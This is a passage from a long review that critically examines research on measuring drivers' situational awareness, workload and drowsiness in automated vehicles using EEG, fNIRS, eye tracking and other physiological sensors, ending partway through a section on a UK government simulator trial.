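Three of the six authors work for Charles River Analytics, and Mica Endsley works for SA Technologies. The 2023 paper describes software being developed to assess workload with fNIRS, and describes plans to extend it to situational awareness. That is a reason to want others to replicate the work, but the 2025 experiment found no correlation between fNIRS and awareness, a result that would not help sell such software.

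The group's next published result was also negative for EEG. In *Physiological Measures of Situation Awareness in Emergency Care* (2026), Festa and co-workers tested people with different amounts of medical training on a simulated emergency. SAGAT scores rose with experience and performance, but neither EEG nor fNIRS correlated with the scores. The researchers recorded from only one location on the head, which may have been the wrong one, and emergency care probably involves more movement than sitting at a screen. Even so, no brain measure consistently tracked what people knew across the three experiments.

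### The same kind of task in another laboratory

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, also used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.) Their 31 participants wore six kinds of sensor while working for 24 minutes each. The task froze twelve times at unpredictable moments, and each time participants were asked 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91. Shen and colleagues appear to have later analysed the same recordings.

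Smith and colleagues varied the task load to produce a range of awareness. Some stretches between freezes contained 9 main events, such as a warning light changing colour, and others contained 18. They collected workload ratings but did not include them in this analysis, so the analysis can't show whether their models predicted awareness separately from load. The measures in the model for total awareness included breathing rate and pupil width, which can both change with effort.

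Their scoring method reduces this problem but adds another. To make the scores less noisy, the team replaced each one with the average of three successive scores, so the load in any one stretch had only a third of its usual influence on the score the model had to predict. But neighbouring averages shared two of their three scores, and every participant appeared in both the training and the test data. A model could therefore do well by picking up on signals that identify the person or the part of the session. As a check, the team also trained models on shuffled scores, and none did as well. But shuffling scores across the whole data set also breaks the link between a person and their usual score, so this check can't rule out that the original models relied on identifying people.

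The results give a rough idea of how much EEG adds to eye tracking. Smith and colleagues scored their models with Q², which is 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average score and 1 for a perfect model. For total awareness, Q² was 0.23 with eye tracking alone, 0.37 with EEG alone and 0.48 with both. The typical error is proportional to √(1 − Q²), so adding EEG to eye tracking reduced it from 88 to 72 per cent of the error from always predicting the average. The researchers say such predictions may not yet be accurate enough for real operations.

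These results also complicate the finding that the signals fail to predict projection. Shen and colleagues sorted people into high and low awareness, and their model predicted projection no better than giving everyone the same label would. Smith and colleagues predicted scores on a continuous scale, and when they combined all six sensors, they predicted projection best (0.34, against 0.21 for perception and 0.29 for comprehension). The failure may therefore be due more to splitting the scores into two groups than to the signals.

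### Absorbed in a screen

Load also affects eye movements. Harris, Eayrs and Lavie (2023) measured this effect in two experiments at University College London, with 20 and 22 participants, reported in *Establishing gaze markers of perceptual load during multi-target visual search*. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover was one of the funders, according to UKRI's *Study tracks attention levels of drivers using auto-pilot mode*.

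Participants searched a screen of 20 small shapes, each an L or an upside-down T with one blue part and one green. In the easy version, they had to find every L. In the hard version, they had to find Ls with one colour arrangement and Ts with the opposite one. They selected a shape by looking at it for half a second. On half the trials, a tone sounded to represent a takeover request, and they had to stop searching and press a key.

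The easy and hard searches used the same displays, so differences in eye movements could not come from what was on the screen. In the first experiment, fixations on shapes that were not targets lasted 222 milliseconds on average in the easy search and 324 in the hard one. When fixations long enough to count as mistaken selections were excluded, the averages still differed, at 191 and 238 milliseconds. The second experiment gave a similar result. The hard search also shortened saccades, but only in the second experiment, where targets were rarer and further apart. Harris and colleagues therefore consider fixation duration the more dependable sign of load.

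A classifier that used the average fixation duration in a trial identified which search a person was doing with 73 per cent accuracy in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Accuracy fell to 58 per cent in both experiments when the classifier used a single fixation. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each participant, so these figures apply to people whose eye movements the classifier was trained on.

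People took 587 milliseconds to respond to the tone during the hard search and 549 during the easy one. A car at 110 km/h travels just over a metre in the extra 38 milliseconds. The delay might be longer on the road because the participants expected a tone on every second trial and kept a hand on the key, whereas a driver may not have had a takeover request for weeks.

The search also affected fixations after the tone. In the first experiment, the hard search lengthened them by 102 milliseconds before the tone and by 36 milliseconds after it. The trial ended when the person pressed the key, so the experiment shows this for only about half a second. Even so, researchers can't assume that a takeover request removes the effects of the non-driving task. The Purdue and Ford team used signals from after the request, so those signals may reflect some of these effects.

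No participants wore glasses or contact lenses, and all rested their heads on a support. The experiments included no traffic, so they measured how absorbed people were in a screen and how fast they reacted, neither of which is the same as situational awareness.

Long fixations were a sign of a demanding search in the London experiments, but other studies have interpreted them as a sign of either good or poor awareness. Pupil area is just as ambiguous. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* uses it to represent visual workload and also includes it in the awareness score, so the score mixes effort and awareness by design.

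### Demands on memory, arithmetic and spatial thinking

Visual search keeps the eyes busy, but a driver may also be on the phone or thinking about work. *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of mental task. In a simulated Level 3 car, 42 drivers each went through 21 takeovers. Before each takeover request, they recalled items from a sequence, counted backwards aloud from 3,000, worked out a direction from a spoken description of a route, or did nothing. They then had ten seconds to take over before an exit, an accident or a patch of fog, and afterwards rated their workload.

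Drivers who rated their task load higher took longer to take over. Each extra point of rated load, on a scale from 1 to 21, added 0.07 seconds more to the takeover time when drivers were calculating than when they were memorising. Over ten points, that difference comes to 0.7 seconds, or about 21 metres at 110 km/h. But the drivers gave their ratings after the takeover, so a slow or difficult takeover may have led them to report a higher load.

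The eye measures come from the two minutes before the takeover request, so the takeover could not have influenced them. As rated load increased, drivers made more fixations and saccades, and the angle between successive saccades became smaller. The paper reports increases of 1.02 and 1.03 per cent per point of rated load, but these numbers look like ratios, which would mean increases of 2 and 3 per cent. The share of time spent in fixations did not change significantly. Pupil area differed between the spatial task and no task but did not vary with rated load.

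Wang and colleagues' drivers made more fixations under load, whereas the people in London made longer ones, which left time for fewer per second. The most likely reason is that the London participants had to inspect each shape closely, while counting backwards does not require the eyes. A system trained to detect high load from fixations in one kind of task could therefore confuse high load with low load in another.

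Gaze dispersion has a similar problem. In *Effects of cognitive tasks on car drivers' behaviors and physiological responses*, a dissertation from Chalmers University of Technology, Nilsson (2022) found that drivers glanced away from the road ahead less often while doing a mental task, but the timing of the remaining glances did not change. Fewer glances at the mirrors mean lower gaze entropy, which Ding and colleagues associated with low awareness. Low entropy could correctly indicate low awareness here, because a driver who doesn't check the mirrors will miss a fast car in the left lane. But a driver who checked them just before the mental task began may know about that car and still have low entropy.

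Nilsson also found that mental tasks did not slow drivers' reactions when the car in front braked, because that car's rapidly growing image triggers braking almost automatically. The tasks did impair driving at junctions, where drivers must decide for themselves what to attend to. A driver can therefore react at normal speed despite understanding the wider situation less well, so studies of load that measure only takeover time can miss the effect on awareness.

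Nilsson argues that load consists of several simultaneous responses to a mental task rather than a single state, and that different physiological measures reflect different responses. Treating these responses separately greatly improved the measurement of load in a simulator. Adjusting an EEG signal for one overall workload rating, as Festa and colleagues did, may therefore remove the effects of only some of these responses.

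### Music, video and news

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, used tasks closer to what people might do in a Level 3 car. Eighteen drivers listened to music, watched an entertainment video, and read news and summarised it aloud, doing each task once on a motorway and once in a city. The researchers report that the news task led to the longest delays, the slowest return of gaze to the road and the lowest awareness.

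Their own data on takeover time only partly support this. On the motorway, takeover time rose from music to video to news, but in the city it was longest with the video. Invalid recordings left only 12 or 13 people in each comparison. Liu and colleagues report effect sizes as d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Multiplying d by √n gives the t statistic, which has to exceed about 2.2 here to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

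| Comparison of takeover times | Effect size (d) | People | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and motorway | 0.68 | 12 | 2.4 |
| News and music | 0.50 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Video and music | 0.33 | 12 | 1.1 |
| News and video | 0.09 | 13 | 0.3 |

Only the difference between city and motorway passes the test. The news task may well delay takeovers, but 12 people are too few to establish this, and the data contain almost no evidence that news is worse than video.

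The result for awareness is even weaker because the drivers rated themselves. Someone who has just struggled to summarise an article while having to attend to a car will probably report both a high workload and a poor grasp of the traffic. The two ratings would then agree even if the driver had seen every car. To show that a demanding non-driving task reduces awareness, and by how much, a study needs to ask drivers questions with right and wrong answers, as in SAGAT.

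### Detecting hazards from passengers' EEG

The highest accuracy for EEG in this area comes from a Tsinghua University study, *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen people watched simulated traffic as passengers, and the data from 11 were usable. Each person attended four sessions on different days and watched about 400 traffic events, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping into the road. In matching harmless events, the other car stayed in its lane or the pedestrian stayed on the pavement.

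A neural network had two tasks. For risk prediction, it had to distinguish an approach to another road user from a stretch of road with nobody near, using EEG from 2 to 0.5 seconds before the event. For danger identification, it had to distinguish dangerous events from both harmless ones and empty road, using EEG from 0.2 seconds before the event began to 1 second after. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, so chance level is always 50 per cent.

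| Task | Test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk prediction | Same person | 95.3% |
| Danger identification | Same person | 85.0% |
| Danger identification | Same person, different session | 77.0% |
| Danger identification | Person not in the training data | 64.9% |

The third row is a rare test of repeatability. The network's performance fell by eight percentage points on a different day, perhaps because the cap sat slightly differently or the person was more tired, and by 20 points on a new person.

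The 95.3 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because an approaching car changes what is on the screen and where people look, and both affect the EEG whether or not the passenger thinks about risk. Activity over the front of the head increased in the second or two before an event, which the team interpreted as anticipation. But frontal electrodes also pick up eye movements, and some of that signal may remain even though the team filtered it.

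Danger identification is a better test because it includes harmless events that look much the same until the other car moves. About 300 milliseconds after a car cut in, the EEG over the back of the head showed a positive wave resembling the P300, an event-related potential that often follows an unexpected or important event. The wave came about 100 milliseconds later for pedestrians from the left, who were harder to see. It was weaker or later when the danger came from the car ahead, which gave a less obvious cue. These differences suggest the wave depends on when people detect a hazard, not only on what appears on the screen.

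But the passengers had no other task. Task load can weaken the brain's responses in traffic, as Wascher and colleagues found for the responses that follow blinks and fixations. If a driver playing a game shows only a small wave when a car cuts in, the driver may have missed the car, or noticed it while the game weakened the response.

Yang, Tan and colleagues labelled each stretch of EEG according to what happened in the traffic, so a cut-in counted as dangerous even if the passenger didn't notice it. A network that matched these labels perfectly would not distinguish passengers who saw the car from those who missed it. It would detect that another vehicle had cut in, which an automated car's own sensors should detect anyway. To turn the method into a measure of awareness, researchers would have to ask passengers what they had noticed, then compare the EEG from noticed and missed cut-ins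 at the same task load.

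## EEG during automation and the driver's later response

If EEG recorded while the car drives itself could predict how well the driver will respond to a takeover request, the car could give a slow driver an earlier or louder warning. But EEG from before the request can't reflect what the driver understands about the traffic afterwards. At the roadworks, a driver who has been reading email starts looking for the cones, the lorry and the fast car only when the tone sounds. The earlier EEG might indicate how alert or busy the driver was when that search began.

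Most experiments on EEG during automation and the driver's later response measured reaction time, workload or vigilance (the ability to keep paying attention over a long period). All three are related to situational awareness, since a driver who is half asleep will probably miss a fast car, but a driver who is wide awake can miss it too.

### A game of Snake before the takeover

*Can EEG Measurements be Used to Estimate the Performance of Taking over* (van Miltenburg, Lemmers and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test. Twenty-three people sat at a simple simulator, with one screen and a gaming wheel, while the car drove itself through a city. In one condition they had nothing else to do, and in the other two they played an easy or a hard version of the game Snake on a laptop beside the screen. At least six times in each condition, a stalled car appeared and the simulator issued a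 takeover request. Drivers had about three seconds to brake if the stalled car was in their own lane, and were supposed to ignore it if it was in the other lane.

The team measured theta, alpha and beta power at three electrodes along the middle of the head, over periods of 10 to 110 seconds before each event. Alpha and beta power differed between drivers who were playing a game and drivers who weren't, but not between the easy and the hard game. Theta power differed only between the hard game and no game. The differences were largest when the team used the last 50 seconds before the event.

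The game also delayed the drivers' braking. They braked after 1.18 seconds on average without a game, 1.34 seconds with the easy game and 1.41 seconds with the hard one. At 50 km/h, a car travels about three metres in the extra 0.23 seconds associated with the hard game. None of the three EEG bands predicted reaction time over any of the six periods, although about one of the 18 tests would be expected to be significant by chance alone.

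This is a little surprising, because the game affected both the EEG and the reaction times, so the two should be related at least through the game. But that relationship would be tiny. The game accounted for at most 9 per cent of the variance in band power and about 5 per cent of the variance in reaction time. If the game were the only link, the correlation between EEG and reaction time would be about

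√0.09 × √0.05 ≈ 0.07

The published statistics suggest that the team analysed roughly 250 braking responses. A sample of that size would almost certainly reveal a correlation of 0.3 but would usually miss one of 0.07. EEG could therefore have been a weak predictor of reaction time in this experiment, but not a strong one.

Reaction time is also a poor measure of awareness here. A driver who brakes for a stalled car in the other lane has perceived the car but misunderstood the situation. Comparing EEG between drivers who braked needlessly and drivers who correctly did nothing would have come closer to testing comprehension.

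*Neurophysiological Characteristics Associated with Driving Abilities in Older Adults* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which older people with cognitive impairment had more disturbed frontal theta activity in their EEG at takeovers and reacted more slowly. This difference between groups doesn't show that a particular driver's theta power before a particular takeover predicts how fast that driver will react.

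### Reaction time as a label for awareness

Li, Lan and colleagues (2020) used reaction time as the ground truth for awareness in *EEG-based Recognition of Driver State Related to Situation Awareness*. Their data came from the public dataset *Multi-channel EEG recordings during a sustained-attention driving task*, in which 27 people aged 22 to 28 each kept a simulated car in its lane for about 90 minutes. The experimenters scheduled the drives after lunch to make the participants sleepy. Every 6 to 10 seconds the car drifted to one side, and the driver had to steer it back as quickly as possible.

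Li and colleagues first worked out how fast each driver reacted when fully alert, using the fastest 5 per cent of reactions as the standard. Take a driver whose standard is 0.6 seconds. The three seconds of EEG before a drift count as "good" awareness if the driver's reaction to that drift, and the average reaction over the previous 90 seconds, are both faster than 0.9 seconds (1.5 times the standard). They count as "poor" if both are slower than 1.5 seconds (2.5 times the standard). The team discarded everything in between. (The paper swaps the two labels where it describes this rule.)

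A neural network that accounted for which electrodes are next to each other labelled 70.6 per cent of the examples correctly. Guessing would get 50 per cent, because the two classes were equal in size. The team always tested the network on a driver it had not been trained on, so the test was fair, and the network clearly detected a difference in the EEG between the two classes.

It probably detected drowsiness. Li and colleagues state that they equate fatigue with poor awareness and alertness with good awareness. But a driver may also react slowly because they were checking a mirror when the drift began, which should improve their awareness. And to react fast, a driver only has to notice that the car is leaving its lane, not understand the traffic. At the roadworks, a driver could correct a drift within half a second without knowing that the lane is about to end or that another car is overtaking.

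The electrodes at the back of the head were the most informative. Alpha power there rises when people close their eyes, which again suggests that the EEG signal reflected drowsiness. A drowsiness detector could be useful in a car, but it would classify a wide-awake driver absorbed in Tetris as having good situational awareness.

The choice of examples probably made the task easier, too. The team included only people with at least 50 examples of each state, which left 11 of the 27. Drivers who stayed alert throughout were therefore excluded, as were all the moments when a driver was only slightly tired. Fatigue builds up over time, so most of the good examples probably came from early in the session and most of the poor ones from late. Anything else that changes over 90 minutes, such as the gel under the electrodes drying out, could then help the network tell the two states apart. Comparing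 good and poor examples from the same ten minutes would remove this problem.

### Can cheaper sensors replace EEG?

*Comparing the Relative Strengths of EEG and Low-Cost Physiological Devices* (Cisler, Greenwood and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an inexpensive eye tracker and heart monitor could predict reaction time as well as EEG. Twenty-five students watched five automated drives of about ten minutes each. About every 13 seconds, an arrow flashed in the corner of the screen for 0.15 seconds. A fifth of the arrows had a completely red tip, which meant that the automation might fail and the student had to press a button. The students also counted billboards, to keep their eyes on the road between arrows.

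The team measured alpha power in the last second before each red arrow, gaze dispersion in the last three seconds and heart-rate variability in the last ten. They calculated heart-rate variability from the intervals R between successive heartbeats:

RMSSD = √[mean of (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ)²]

A heart beating 70 times a minute beats only about 12 times in ten seconds, so each value is calculated from about ten differences and is very noisy.

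Alpha power over the parietal area (the upper back of the head) and heart-rate variability together helped model reaction time. The effect of each measure depended on the other and on how long the session had lasted. The relationship was very weak. The two measures and the time period accounted for 2 per cent of the variance in reaction time, which reduces the typical prediction error by about 1 per cent (√0.98 ≈ 0.99). Differences between people and between trials accounted for another 40 per cent. Gaze dispersion contributed nothing, and the researchers dropped it from the model.

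Cisler and colleagues conclude that the cheap devices are not sensitive enough on their own. The same figures suggest that combining them with EEG wasn't sensitive enough either, at least for predicting single responses.

The button presses measured how fast people noticed a symbol, not what they knew about the traffic. The students also answered a few questions about the drive, such as whether the car was in the far right lane. These resemble SAGAT questions, but the team asked only three per drive and used them to keep the students engaged, not as ground truth for the physiological signals.

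### Trust and workload in between

A physiological signal that predicts takeovers may reflect something other than awareness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*. Their data appear to come from the same experiment in which 42 drivers each memorised, calculated or worked out directions before 21 takeovers, and 812 of the takeovers gave usable data. The sensors recorded eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance, but not EEG, and the drivers rated their workload and their trust in the automation.

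The team used a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once and can separate direct links from indirect ones. None of the physiological signals or eye measures was directly linked to takeover time or to takeover quality, which the team judged by how hard the driver braked and how far the car strayed from its lane. All the links were indirect, through trust or workload. Drivers who trusted the car more took over later but more smoothly, and drivers with a higher workload also took over later.

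To calculate the size of an indirect link, the model multiplies the steps along it. Eye activity (more fixations and saccades, and larger pupils) was linked to trust at 0.29, and trust to takeover time at 0.137. Eye activity was linked to workload at 0.08, and workload to takeover time at 0.202. The total is

0.29 × 0.137 + 0.08 × 0.202 ≈ 0.056

A driver whose eye activity is one standard deviation above average would therefore take control 0.056 standard deviations later than average. If takeover times have a standard deviation of one second, that delay is 56 milliseconds, too short to help predict a single takeover.

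The model is also somewhat doubtful. One of its six measures of fit is 0.931, below the acceptable range of 0.95 to 0.97 in the paper's own table. Drivers also gave their trust ratings, like their workload ratings, after the takeover, although the team told them to judge the period before it.

### EEG and self-rated awareness

Some of the same researchers later recorded EEG in *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). The 48 participants used a simulated Level 2 car that failed six times without issuing a takeover request. For example, it didn't detect a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Most drivers had a display that marked the objects the car had detected, its planned path, or both, so they could notice that something was missing. After each failure, the drivers rated their awareness on SART.

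The team compared alpha power P during each event with the four seconds before it:

change = (P_event − P_before) / P_before

Parietal alpha power was lower when drivers rated their awareness higher, which is consistent with alpha power usually falling when people attend to what they see. But the model, which also included trust, accounted for only 5 per cent of the variance. In the most extreme case, alpha power rose to about 30 times its earlier level (a relative change of 29.3). An increase that large probably came from movement, a loose electrode or an unusually low starting value, and a few such cases could strongly affect the result.

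Drivers with higher awareness ratings were also more likely to take over before a collision. But SART ratings depend partly on how an event turned out, which could also help explain the EEG result. Drivers who intervened probably made more effort during the event, which would lower alpha power, and then rated their awareness highly because they had avoided a collision. Analysing only events in which the driver took over successfully would reduce this problem.

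Wang, He and colleagues also tried to fit models in which the display changes the driver's awareness and awareness changes the physiological signals, but none fitted the data acceptably. The paper's discussion also contradicts its results by describing a "night-time vigilance effect" in which drivers were more aware at night, when the ratings were significantly lower at night than during the day. Drivers also took over successfully less often at night, which fits the lower ratings.

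### An hour of driving with two EEG systems

Drowsiness is a particular problem for any EEG measure of awareness because it can change the same frequency bands. In *Mind the road*, Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) measured how much these bands change in an hour. Twenty-eight people each made two hour-long simulated night drives at 80 km/h. In one they steered by hand, and in the other they monitored the car while it steered itself, as in a Level 2 car. Cars stood along the roadside, and participants had to press a button whenever one stuck out into their lane.

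Everyone wore two EEG systems at once. One was an ordinary cap with 24 electrodes. The other was a flexible grid of ten electrodes that sticks to the skin around one ear and on the forehead, so it needs no electrodes in the hair. Scanlon and colleagues report the results in decibels. A difference of d decibels means that the power changes by a factor of 10^(d/10), which gives these increases:

| Increase in band power | Cap | Grid |
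|---|---|---|
| Alpha, automated compared with manual | 55% | 33% |
| Theta, automated compared with manual | 14% | 30% |
| Beta, automated compared with manual | 17% | 31% |
| Alpha, last ten minutes compared with first | 36% | 26% |
| Theta, last ten minutes compared with first | 29% | 20% |
| Beta, last ten minutes compared with first | 16% | 18% |

All three EEG bands were stronger when the car steered itself, and all three rose during the hour. The participants' eyelids drooped more in the automated drive, and they felt sleepier after each drive than before it. So the EEG changes fit a loss of vigilance.

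The participants still noticed the badly parked cars, and their responses were correct about 99 per cent of the time in both drives. Even if every error was a missed hazard, they missed at most about one hazard in ten. Their reaction times did not change overall during the hour. The task was easy because each car stayed in view for 3.5 seconds, and a harder task might have revealed a decline. But in this simple perceptual task, alpha power rose by about a third without any clear loss of awareness. A system that treated the rise as a sign of low awareness would have given many false warnings.

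These results also weaken an argument by van Miltenburg and colleagues, who ran their three conditions in the same order for everyone. They thought growing boredom was unlikely to explain their EEG differences, because theta power had risen, which they took as a sign of increasing mental effort. But theta power also rose in Scanlon and colleagues' experiment, during an hour of very monotonous driving. Some of the differences between playing Snake and not playing may therefore be due to the passage of time.

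Scanlon and colleagues argue that EEG can reveal a loss of vigilance earlier than driving performance can. In the cap EEG recordings, alpha and theta power differed significantly from the first ten-minute block by the second, whereas lane keeping became significantly worse only in the fifth. But if two measures start to change at the same time, the one with less random variation reaches significance sooner. Lane keeping may have been getting worse all along, since the average deviation rose steadily from 0.53 to 0.62 metres.

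Both systems showed every effect in the same direction, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to avoid a cap, but the sizes differed. Automation raised theta power about twice as much in the grid as in the cap, so a warning threshold set with one system would not work with the other. The gap may have arisen because the grid's forehead electrode is closer to the eyes, and the researchers acknowledge that eye activity may have affected theta power. The grid's forehead signal was also too noisy or incomplete in six people, so its theta and beta figures come from only 21.

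### Would the same driver give the same signal next week?

Agreement between two systems worn at the same time doesn't make a signal repeatable. To test that, researchers have to record the same people on separate occasions. They usually express the result as an intraclass correlation, which in its simplest form is

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

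If alpha power has a variance of 8 between people and 2 between one person's sessions, the coefficient is 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8. A value of 1 would mean that each person's result was the same in every session.

A high coefficient can give false confidence, though. Stable differences between people, such as skull thickness, raise the coefficient without helping a car to judge its driver. A car needs to detect a change within one person, for instance between alert and inattentive driving, and changes are harder to measure reliably. If power varies equally between people in both states, the reliability of the change is

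r_change = (r − c) / (1 − c)

where r is the reliability of each measurement and c is the correlation between the two states across people. *Neural signatures of engagement in driving* reported a reliability of 0.88 for its EEG measures. If people's alert and inattentive levels correlate at 0.8, the change has a reliability of only 0.08/0.2, or 0.4. A car that learned on Monday how much its owner's alpha power rises with inattention would then have only a rough guide on Friday. The Tsinghua network's drop in accuracy on a different day may be an example of this problem.

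### Electrodes around the ear

To use EEG in a car, drivers would also need electrodes they can put on quickly. Wascher, Arnau and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Mental Load During Realistic Driving Simulations*, tested thin strips of electrodes that stick to the skin around each ear. They recruited 395 people aged 67 to 76, a far larger group than in most EEG studies of driving, and had them drive a simulated route manually. An expert had rated each part of the route as low, medium or high in task load, so the experiment measured workload rather than situational awareness.

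The strips detected differences in load. Theta power rose from the easy parts of the route to the hard ones, and an EEG-based estimate of mental demand correlated strongly with the expert's ratings. Alpha power was expected to fall as load rose, but it didn't change. The recordings still contained large disturbances from movement after cleaning, so the team also divided the power at each frequency by a measure of total power across all frequencies. With this correction, alpha fell as expected.

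The correction itself could cause that fall. In a simplified example with only two bands, theta is 3 and alpha is 4. The team's measure of the total is the square root of the sum of squares, which is 5, so the alpha fraction is 4/5, or 0.8. If theta doubles to 6 and alpha stays at 4, the total becomes 7.2 and the alpha fraction drops to 0.55, so alpha appears to have fallen by almost a third. With the 29 frequencies in the actual analysis, the effect would be smaller but in the same direction.

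Simulator sickness forced 113 people to stop before the 30-kilometre point. Of the 282 who reached it, the team could analyse 216. They lost 49 to EEG problems, mostly reference electrodes that hadn't recorded properly, and 17 to incomplete or corrupt simulator data. So even in a laboratory, about one in six of the drivers who reached that point had no usable EEG. Each person made only one drive, so the analysis can't show how repeatable the signal is.

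### Alpha bursts on real roads

Muscle activity and electrical interference disturb the EEG more in a real car than in a simulator. Sonnleitner (2012), in *Die physiologische Erfassung des Fahrerzustandes*, a dissertation from the University of Düsseldorf, found that alpha spindles are less affected by this noise than average alpha power is. Alpha spindles are short bursts of alpha activity in which the EEG forms a regular wave that grows and then fades. A program counts how many occur per minute.

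Tense jaw or neck muscles produce electrical activity at many frequencies, including those in the alpha band. If a driver's true alpha power is 10 and muscle activity adds 5, the measured average rises by half even though the brain signal is the same. The program counts a burst only where the EEG has a clear peak at one frequency. Muscle activity normally lacks such a peak, so the count stays about the same. Strong interference could still hide real bursts and make the count too low.

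Sonnleitner counted bursts in 28 people in a simulator and then in 40 people on a motorway. For safety, adaptive cruise control kept the distance to the car in front, and a trained passenger had a second set of pedals. Drivers listened for keywords in an audiobook during some stretches and searched for targets on a display near the navigation system during others. In both settings, bursts became more frequent while drivers listened and less frequent while they searched. Burst measures separated the conditions more clearly than alpha power did.

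A third experiment, on a closed test track, measured how quickly drivers braked. Twenty people followed a car that braked abruptly from time to time. They touched the brake pedal 728 milliseconds after its brake lights came on when they were only driving, and after 803 milliseconds when they were also listening to an audiobook. They took 64 milliseconds longer to lift their foot from the accelerator with the audiobook, so most of the delay arose before they moved. Bursts were also more frequent with the audiobook, and both burst frequency and braking times rose as the drive went on. These results link bursts to slower reactions on average, but they don't establish that a driver who has just had several bursts will brake late the next time.

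A classifier using the bursts from three-minute blocks recognised whether a driver was listening to the audiobook with a median error of 8 per cent. It was right about 90 per cent of the time for 11 of the 20 drivers, but close to guessing for four. Three minutes is also a long time on the road, since a car at 110 km/h covers about 5.5 kilometres. Sonnleitner cites an earlier study that used alpha power from only ten seconds at a time and reached 70 per cent accuracy for just eight of 17 drivers.

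The more serious problem for conditional automation is that bursts became rarer while drivers searched the display. Sonnleitner interprets bursts as a sign that the brain is suppressing visual information, but a driver searching a screen is taking in a lot of it. A driver playing a game on a tablet might therefore have as few bursts as one studying the traffic. An eye tracker could easily distinguish the two. Bursts might be more useful when the driver's eyes are already on the road, because they could indicate that the driver is listening to an audiobook and taking in little of what is ahead.

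## The British government's trial with 97 drivers

The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a trial that recorded eye movements and EEG as members of the public took over from a simulated self-driving car. Lacuna, a research agency, ran the trial with University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. The department wanted to know which non-driving tasks are safe in a car that drives itself, and how to measure situational awareness after a takeover request.

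### Eight drives in two simulators

UCL's simulator was an SUV facing a curved screen that covered 180 degrees, with small displays in place of its mirrors. Loughborough's was a Ford Ka surrounded by three flat screens, with the mirror images projected onto them. Participants at both sites wore eye-tracking glasses that recorded 50 times a second, although the sites used different models.

Each participant made eight drives on a three-lane motorway. In six of them they did a non-driving task while the car drove itself:

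- watching a film on a phone in a dashboard cradle
- playing Tetris on a handheld phone
- reading a magazine
- solving a word search or sudoku
- sipping water
- "eating popcorn", which meant moving cotton balls from a bag to a cup below the chin

In the other two drives they had nothing to do. After two to four minutes, a beep and a written message prompted them to take control. They drove manually for 30 seconds, then the simulation paused and they filled in SART and a workload questionnaire.

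The drives used two scenarios. In the roadworks scenario, the car travelled at 109 km/h and issued the request shortly before the first warning sign. About 20 seconds later, an overhead sign set a limit of 80 km/h, so the driver had to slow down. In the congestion scenario, the car moved at 60 km/h in dense traffic and issued the request as the traffic cleared, so the driver had to speed up with the other cars. Participants did each task in only one scenario, and the researchers varied the pairings and the order.

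Average takeover times ranged from 3.1 seconds with no task at UCL to 5.3 seconds with Tetris at Loughborough. The slowest driver took 24.4 seconds, after reading a magazine. But drivers could take over quickly without first stopping the task. At UCL, only 12 per cent of drivers paused Tetris and put the phone down before driving, and only 16 per cent paused the film.

### Who could take part

The researchers recruited 97 people, 66 at UCL and 31 at Loughborough, though elsewhere they give the total as 96. They analysed data from 63 people at UCL and 24 at Loughborough, so UCL lost about one in twenty of its participants and Loughborough almost a quarter. These participants were lost because of simulator sickness, missing eye-tracking data or failure to follow the instructions, but the researchers don't say how many were lost for each reason.

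The researchers excluded many people before the trial began. Participants had to be able to read and drive without glasses because they would be wearing the eye tracker. The researchers also turned away people prone to car sickness, because sickness might have stopped them from finishing the drives or altered their signals. They excluded people with migraine, epilepsy, light sensitivity or speeding fines, and people taking medication that slows reactions.

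The researchers describe the sample as representative of the British population, and it was more varied than the student groups in many other experiments. But these exclusions removed many of the people for whom the equipment was most likely to fail, so the loss of 10 people out of 97 is weak evidence of how often eye tracking would fail among all drivers. The sample also included few older drivers, who often need glasses, with only 10 of the 87 over 65.

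### Dry electrodes, hair and speech

Only UCL recorded EEG. Its cap had 32 dry electrodes, which touch the scalp without gel or paste. They are quick to fit and leave the hair clean, which would matter to drivers who had to wear them. But the contact is poorer than with gel, so they usually pick up more interference and shift more easily when the head moves.

Four of the 63 people at UCL (6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 15 per cent) could not wear the cap because thick braids, large buns or similar hairstyles kept the electrodes off the scalp. The true loss of EEG data is probably higher, because this figure doesn't include recordings that were too noisy.

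Losing data because of hair is worse for a car maker than losing it at random. A camera that loses track of a driver's eyes for a second will usually find them again, but an EEG cap that doesn't fit a driver's hair may not work for that driver on any journey. Hair texture and styles also differ between ethnic groups, so a system that fails with braids, for instance, would exclude Black drivers more often than white ones. The grid that Scanlon and colleagues tested avoids this problem because it needs no electrodes in the hair.

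The researchers considered Loughborough's EEG system too invasive because it needed paste. The takeover procedure would also have disturbed the EEG signal, since drivers had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher pressed a button to give them control. Speaking tenses the jaw muscles, which lie under the temporal electrodes. The tongue also carries an electrical charge, so its movements shift the voltage across the head, mostly at low frequencies that can overlap with theta. Averaging across drives would not have removed the disturbance, because every driver would have said the same words at the moment of takeover.

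Despite the speech, analysts could still have used most of the EEG recorded before drivers at Loughborough spoke, since they took about four seconds on average to say they were ready. UCL's procedure was better but still involved muscle activity, because drivers took control by pressing a pedal or turning the wheel by more than five degrees.

### Where the drivers looked

The researchers measured how long drivers looked at each of seven areas, from the takeover request to the end of the 30 seconds of manual driving.

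| Area | Loughborough (seconds) | UCL (seconds) |
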